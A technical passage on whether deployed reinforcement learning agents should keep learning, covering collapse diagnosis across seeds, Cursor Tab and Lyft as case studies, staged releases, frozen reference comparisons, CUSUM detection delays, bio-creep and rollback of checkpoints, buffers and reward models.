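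Wang's experiments show why the restart should come before the collapse. When every attempt at a household task failed, the small prediction reward was the main difference between their rewards, and GRPO magnified it by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. One model's success rate ended at 1.0% with this division but reached 51.6% when trained without it from the start, about the same as a model without the prediction reward. When Wang removed the division 70 steps after a collapse, the success rate stayed at zero in all 11 later tests. A change that prevents a collapse may therefore fail to reverse one, so its failure after a collapse does not rule out the suspected cause.

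### Why one run is not enough

A useless change can easily look effective by chance. In the world-model study, five in eight runs collapsed. If runs collapse at that rate whatever the operators do, a test with one unchanged copy and one altered copy has a 23% chance that only the unchanged copy collapses.

Eight copies of each make the comparison much more reliable. If six unchanged copies collapse and only one altered copy does, chance alone would produce a result at least that favourable to the change about 2% of the time. With four changes to test, the risk that at least one looks this good by chance rises to about 8%, so the operators should repeat the best result with new seeds. Even if no altered copy collapses, the true collapse rate could still be substantial, since at a rate of 31% all eight copies would survive about 5% of the time.

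Real differences between seeds can be large. In another of Wang's experiments, two of three runs with the same recipe ended at zero success, while the third reached 85.0%. In the world-model study, a run with one seed collapsed on one type of graphics card, where its average return fell from a peak of 99 to −32. With the same seed on another type of card, the return peaked at 168 and ended at 158. Fixing the seed does not guarantee the same outcome on different hardware.

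Copies from one checkpoint also share any problems that had already developed in it. If they all collapse, the explanation may apply only to that training run. Repeating the diagnosis with plateau checkpoints from several independent runs shows whether the explanation holds for those runs too.

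## Keeping a learning agent in service

An operator can rule out late-onset collapse by ending training and freezing the agent's weights, as developers have usually done. AlphaGo did not learn during its matches, and the reinforcement learning agents that steered stratospheric balloons and controlled fusion experiments also ran with fixed policies. But a frozen agent can still get worse because the world around it changes.

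### The case for continued learning

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning Should Be Continual*, argue that an agent should keep learning in service if it still receives a trustworthy reward and cannot reach an optimal policy with the resources it has. They exempt tasks such as checkers, where a program has provably solved the game and has nothing left to learn. Elsewhere, they expect change from four sources:

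- The agent's own actions alter its surroundings. A recommendation system that keeps suggesting one kind of video changes what its users like.
- The environment changes for other reasons, such as the seasons, worn machinery or a shift in the market.
- The goal changes, for example when a regulator adds a safety rule.
- The agent meets situations that its training never covered, because the world is far more complex than anything it can represent.

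Researchers illustrated the drawback of freezing a policy with a simulated pendulum whose joint rusts. The agent had to swing the pendulum up and keep it there while friction in the joint grew over 250,000 steps. Every 30,000 steps, the researchers copied the policy and froze the copy. The frozen copies did worse as the joint stiffened, while the learning agent stayed close to the best achievable performance. The trend was the same across 30 runs. Without rust, the later frozen copies did as well as the learning agent, so continued learning brought no benefit once the policy was good.

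The pendulum agent estimated values with a linear function of fixed features. It had no hidden units that could become dormant, so the experiment doesn't show that a deep network would have kept learning equally well. Behdin and colleagues treat loss of plasticity as a problem with particular learning methods that has no bearing on whether a task calls for continual learning. The distinction is reasonable, but it weakens their advice to operators because the definition they adopt classifies a task as continual if the best agents never stop learning, and an operator's agent may not be one of the best.

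### The case for freezing

A team can test a frozen policy thoroughly, list the situations in which it fails, and rely on the results as long as conditions stay the same. After an update, those results describe a policy that is no longer in use. Schaul and colleagues found that an Atari agent's policy can change considerably between updates even when its performance has plateaued.

Medical regulators have followed this reasoning. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, explain that the US Food and Drug Administration had until then approved only "locked" algorithms, with a separate review for later changes. The agency had just proposed letting a company agree on an update procedure in advance and then follow it without further review.

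Behdin and colleagues rightly reply that freezing also carries risks, because a fixed policy degrades as the world changes or depends on people to step in. But a frozen agent gets worse only when something outside it changes, while the simulated ant and physical cart-pole agents, which kept learning, got worse at tasks that had stayed the same. Whether to freeze an agent therefore depends on how quickly the world changes and how reliably the agent learns. Freezing makes more sense for a stable task that the agent already does well than for a market that changes by the hour.

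### Two products that learn from live use

Behdin and colleagues cite two commercial systems as successes. Cursor Tab suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its reward with a simplified version, in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has a probability $p$ of acceptance, showing it earns on average

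$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model does best by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance. The training method needs data from the current policy, so each update makes the existing data stale. Cursor therefore releases each new version to users and collects their responses, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

By Cursor's own figures, the new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, the number of accepted suggestions would hardly have changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. Users mainly saw fewer suggestions they didn't want. The comparison was with an older model, so it doesn't show how much worse the new model would have done if Cursor had stopped training it.

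The other system matches Lyft's drivers with riders. As Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023) describe in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, it estimates $V(s)$, the amount a driver at a given place and time can expect to earn over the next few hours. Every few seconds it pairs drivers and riders to make the total gain as large as possible. Leaving out cancellations, the gain from a trip is

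$$r + \gamma^{d}\, V(s') - V(s),$$

where $r$ is the fare, $d$ is the length of the trip and $s'$ is the driver's situation at the destination. Suppose a driver's current position is worth $30. Ignoring the discount, a $20 trip to a suburb worth $15 gains $5, but a $12 trip to a busy district worth $35 gains $17. The system uses the outcome of each match to correct its estimates, so they follow the market. Around New Year's Eve in Miami, when demand rose and drivers were scarce, the estimates climbed above the previous week's and came back down a few days later.

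Lyft tested the system by switching the new method on and off for whole regions at a time, because two separate groups of users would have shared the same drivers. Most measures took two to three hours to settle after a switch. With the new method on, Lyft failed to find a driver for 13% fewer requests, and riders cancelled 3% less often. Using internal models, Lyft estimated the additional revenue at more than $30 million a year.

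When the new method was off, Lyft matched riders without reinforcement learning, so the experiment measures the benefit of using learned values at all, not the benefit of continuing to update them. Testing a frozen set of learned values too would have separated the two. Azagirre and colleagues decided against a deep network, which they considered too opaque for such a critical system, and built their estimates by adding up values for places, times and types of vehicle. Lyft's success is therefore weak evidence that deep networks can learn safely in service.

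### Learning in a separate copy

An agent can keep learning without every update reaching its users. One way to arrange this has five steps:

1. Train a separate copy on data from service while the approved version continues to do the work.
2. Save a checkpoint at regular intervals and test it on a fixed set of tasks that includes rare failures.
3. If the checkpoint passes, give it to a small share of users or machines.
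4. Compare it with a frozen reference version that is serving a similar group at the same time.
5. Extend the release if the results hold up, and otherwise return to an earlier version according to a rule written in advance.

Parts of this procedure are already in use. Cursor tests each new version of Composer before releasing it. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* presents an open-source recipe for training coding agents on user feedback, which includes comparing the updated model with the original on live users before full deployment. Behdin and colleagues also recommend continuous monitoring and a fallback policy, so their position is compatible with most of these steps.

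The fixed tests need to include staged dangerous situations, because the agent may have forgotten how to avoid failures it no longer encounters. Ordinary use is a slow way to find them. To be 95% confident that an agent fails in fewer than one in 10,000 episodes, an operator needs about 30,000 episodes in a row without a failure. If all the failures come from one dangerous situation that arises once in 100 episodes, starting the agent in that situation 300 times without a failure gives the same assurance, provided the staged situation is realistic.

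A small release limits the harm a bad checkpoint can do, but it also provides less evidence about the checkpoint. A 1% release would give Cursor Tab more than 300,000 requests in two hours, but would give a company with 100 robots only one robot to test on. A small release also leaves a method like Tab's with little training data, because only a small share of users are interacting with the newest policy. This is a problem for Composer, since Jackson and colleagues found its feedback so noisy that training needs large batches even when all the data are fresh. An agent with a replay buffer can make better use of data from the approved version.

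### Telling a worse agent from a harder world

If an agent's score falls, a frozen reference shows whether conditions have changed. Suppose the learning agent used to succeed at 82% of its tasks and the reference at 80%. Now the agent succeeds at 60% and the reference at 70%. The reference has not changed, so its loss of 10 points suggests that the tasks have become harder. The learning agent has lost 22 points, and the other 12 are probably its own decline:

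$$(60 - 70) - (82 - 80) = -12.$$

The learning agent and the reference version have to serve at the same time, on similar tasks assigned at random. Comparing the agent's results from this week with the reference's results from last week would again mix the effects of changes in the agent with the effects of changes in the tasks.

The subtraction assumes that harder conditions affect the learner and its frozen copies equally. But in the rusting pendulum, the frozen copies lost performance while the learner adapted, so a learner that had become slightly worse at adapting could still have looked good compared with an old copy. An operator can reduce this problem by adding a more recent frozen copy, while keeping the old one to show long-term change.

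The agent can also affect the frozen reference through a shared environment. If a learning version of Lyft's system sent too many drivers to the wrong part of a city, a frozen version serving other riders there would also do worse, and the operator might blame the market. The two versions must therefore run in separate regions or at alternating times, as in Lyft's experiment.

### How long a fall goes unnoticed

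Scores are noisy, so an operator who reacts to every low one will raise many false alarms. A cumulative-sum test adds up the evidence instead. Let $z_n$ be how far the $n$th score lies below its normal level, in standard deviations of the noise. To detect a fall of $\delta$ standard deviations, the test keeps a running total,

$$C_n = \max\left(0,\; C_{n-1} + z_n - \frac{\delta}{2}\right),$$

and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. While the agent is healthy, the total drifts towards zero. After the fall, it grows by $\delta/2$ per score on average. If the scores are independent and the operator knows their distribution before and after the fall, no other test with the same rate of false alarms has a shorter worst-case average delay, as Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2009) explain in *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes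 in Distributions*.

The usual way to state the false alarm rate is the average number of scores before a false alarm, $\gamma$, which *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) calls the average run length. When $\gamma$ is large, the shortest possible delay is approximately

$$\frac{\log \gamma}{D},$$

where $D$ is the KL divergence between the scores after the fall and those before it. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) traces this result to the statistician Gary Lorden. For normally distributed scores with constant noise, $D$ is $\delta^2/2$. With one false alarm per 10,000 scores, the formula gives a delay of 74 scores for a fall of half a standard deviation and about 5 for a fall of two.

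The formula is too pessimistic for small falls. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, use a closer approximation, which for this test becomes

$$\frac{2\left(e^{-\delta b} + \delta b - 1\right)}{\delta^2},$$

where $b$ is the alarm threshold plus 1.166. The last column of the table assumes one update and one score every five hours, which is Composer's pace.

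| Fall, in standard deviations | Scores needed, simple formula | Scores needed, closer approximation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 74 | 49 | 10 to 15 days |
| 1 | 18 | 15 | 3 to 4 days |
| 2 | 5 | 4.5 | about 1 day |

If each score is the success rate on 100 randomly chosen tasks, and the agent normally succeeds at 80% of them, one standard deviation is 4 points. An agent that lost 2 points would stay in service for at least ten days on average before the alarm went off. Testing on 400 tasks halves the standard deviation to 2 points, so the same loss takes about three days to detect.

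An operator can also accept more false alarms. At this pace, one false alarm per 10,000 scores means one in almost six years, which is very strict if an alarm only triggers a pause and a larger test. If the operator allows one every 100 scores, or about every three weeks, the delay in detecting a drop of half a standard deviation is 15 scores instead of 49.

The test works best when it is set for the size of fall that occurs. By the same approximation, a test set for a fall of two standard deviations needs about 270 scores, or eight weeks, to detect a fall of half a standard deviation. A test set for a fall of half a standard deviation detects a fall of two standard deviations in about 8 scores, so it makes sense to set the test for the smallest fall that matters.

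Comparing the agent with a frozen reference adds noise because both scores vary. If their errors are independent and equally large, the difference between them is about 1.4 times as noisy as either score. Detecting a drop of half the original standard deviation then takes about 87 scores instead of 49. Testing both versions on the same tasks can remove some of the added noise.

These delays also depend on the scores being independent, and rewards often are not. In *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg and Mannor (2020) trained agents on three simulated control tasks, froze them, and then made the environment harder. On one task, a test of the average reward missed even a tripling of the penalty for effort, and an ordinary cumulative-sum test also did poorly. Their own tests, which give less weight to the noisiest parts of an episode, detected every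 increase in this penalty, usually within a few episodes.

To control false alarms, Greenberg and Mannor built simulated histories by drawing whole episodes at random from a record of normal performance, then set the test's threshold so that only 5% of these histories raised an alarm. Keeping the episodes whole preserves how rewards within an episode depend on each other. Greenberg and Mannor designed the method for an agent that no longer learns, so it suits the frozen reference well. Applying it to a learning agent takes more care, because the agent's real ability may vary a little from one healthy checkpoint to the next.

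### Slow decline that passes every comparison

Performance can also fall too gradually for any single comparison to detect. If each update lowers the score by 0.1 points and an operator compares each version only with the previous one, every update will look harmless. At one update every five hours, the score will fall about 14 points in 30 days.

Drug researchers call this kind of decline bio-creep. It can occur when each new treatment only has to be about as good as the last one approved. Feng and colleagues simulated the same problem for medical software that sorts patients into sick and healthy. They allowed an update to be up to 5 points worse on one measure if it was better on another. In one simulation, each proposed version lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the measure that declined alternated with each version. In a second simulation, the proposals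 improved for a while and then alternated between periods of decline and improvement. The table shows the final sensitivity, the share of sick patients that the approved software identified.

| What a new version has to match | Steady decline | Improvement, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the software never changes | 0.788 | 0.697 |
| The original version | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| The latest approved version | 0.715 | 0.801 |
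| Every approved version | 0.778 | 0.799 |

Comparing new versions only with the latest one allowed the steady decline. Comparing them only with the original prevented most of it, but in the second simulation the software still lost much of what it had gained. Comparing them with every approved version was the only rule that worked well in both simulations. That rule also limited the expected number of bad approvals over time, which may explain part of its advantage.

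For an agent with hundreds of checkpoints, comparing each new one with only the best past checkpoint is more practical than comparing it with all of them. The best recorded score is partly luck, so the operator should choose the best checkpoint on one set of tests and measure it again on another. If several measures matter, a different checkpoint may be best on each, so the operator needs a separate limit for each measure.

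Old scores are not enough for this comparison, because conditions may have changed since. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that earlier methods for limiting approval errors work only if the data distribution stays the same. In a simulation by Feng and colleagues where the ranking of versions kept changing, even the strict rule ended with a sensitivity of 0.633, while the original version would have reached 0.773. They suggest a full expert review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between. An agent that changes several times a day probably needs such reviews much more often.

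### Restoring more than the weights

When the agent triggers the rollback rule, the operator can immediately redeploy the best past checkpoint, because an agent that acts without training needs little more than its weights. Resuming training from that checkpoint is harder because several other parts of the system have also changed since the checkpoint was saved.

The optimizer's running averages should come from the same point in training as the restored weights. Averages from after the collapse would update the restored policy using gradients from the collapsed one. Ellis and colleagues found that clearing the averages is not a safe alternative.

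When rolling an agent back to a checkpoint, the operator can also restore the replay buffer saved with it. Starting with an empty buffer risks primacy bias, while keeping the current one may fill the training batches with the failed policy's behaviour. The operator can store the later failures separately and use them for testing and, in small amounts, for training. An agent that learns only from fresh data has no replay buffer, but it should still discard data that the withdrawn version collected.

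A reward model retrained during the decline may have learned from the failed policy's outputs, so the operator should restore the version that matches the checkpoint. The operator also has to correct whatever caused the decline, whether the reward model or something else, before training resumes. If the settings are unchanged after a rollback, the agent could collapse in the same way again.

Restoring an earlier version of the agent doesn't undo changes in its environment. Users may have changed their habits in response to the failed version, and a robot may have damaged its equipment. The restored agent should therefore go through the small release again, even though it worked well before.

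### Has a deployed agent collapsed?

Neither Lyft's account nor Cursor's two accounts describe a late-onset collapse in service. The closest case is Composer's falling edit rate, which Cursor corrected. But these accounts provide little evidence of how often collapse happens, because Lyft reports on weeks of experiments and Cursor on comparisons between versions, and neither publishes a long record of its agent's performance. Companies also have more reason to publish improvements than failures.

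Good monitoring makes it harder to tell how often collapse happens. If performance falls and the operator restores an earlier version two days later, the agent's record shows only a short dip, and nobody learns whether the fall would have lasted. Operators could make the risk measurable by publishing how many updates they released, how many they withdrew, and how far performance had fallen each time.
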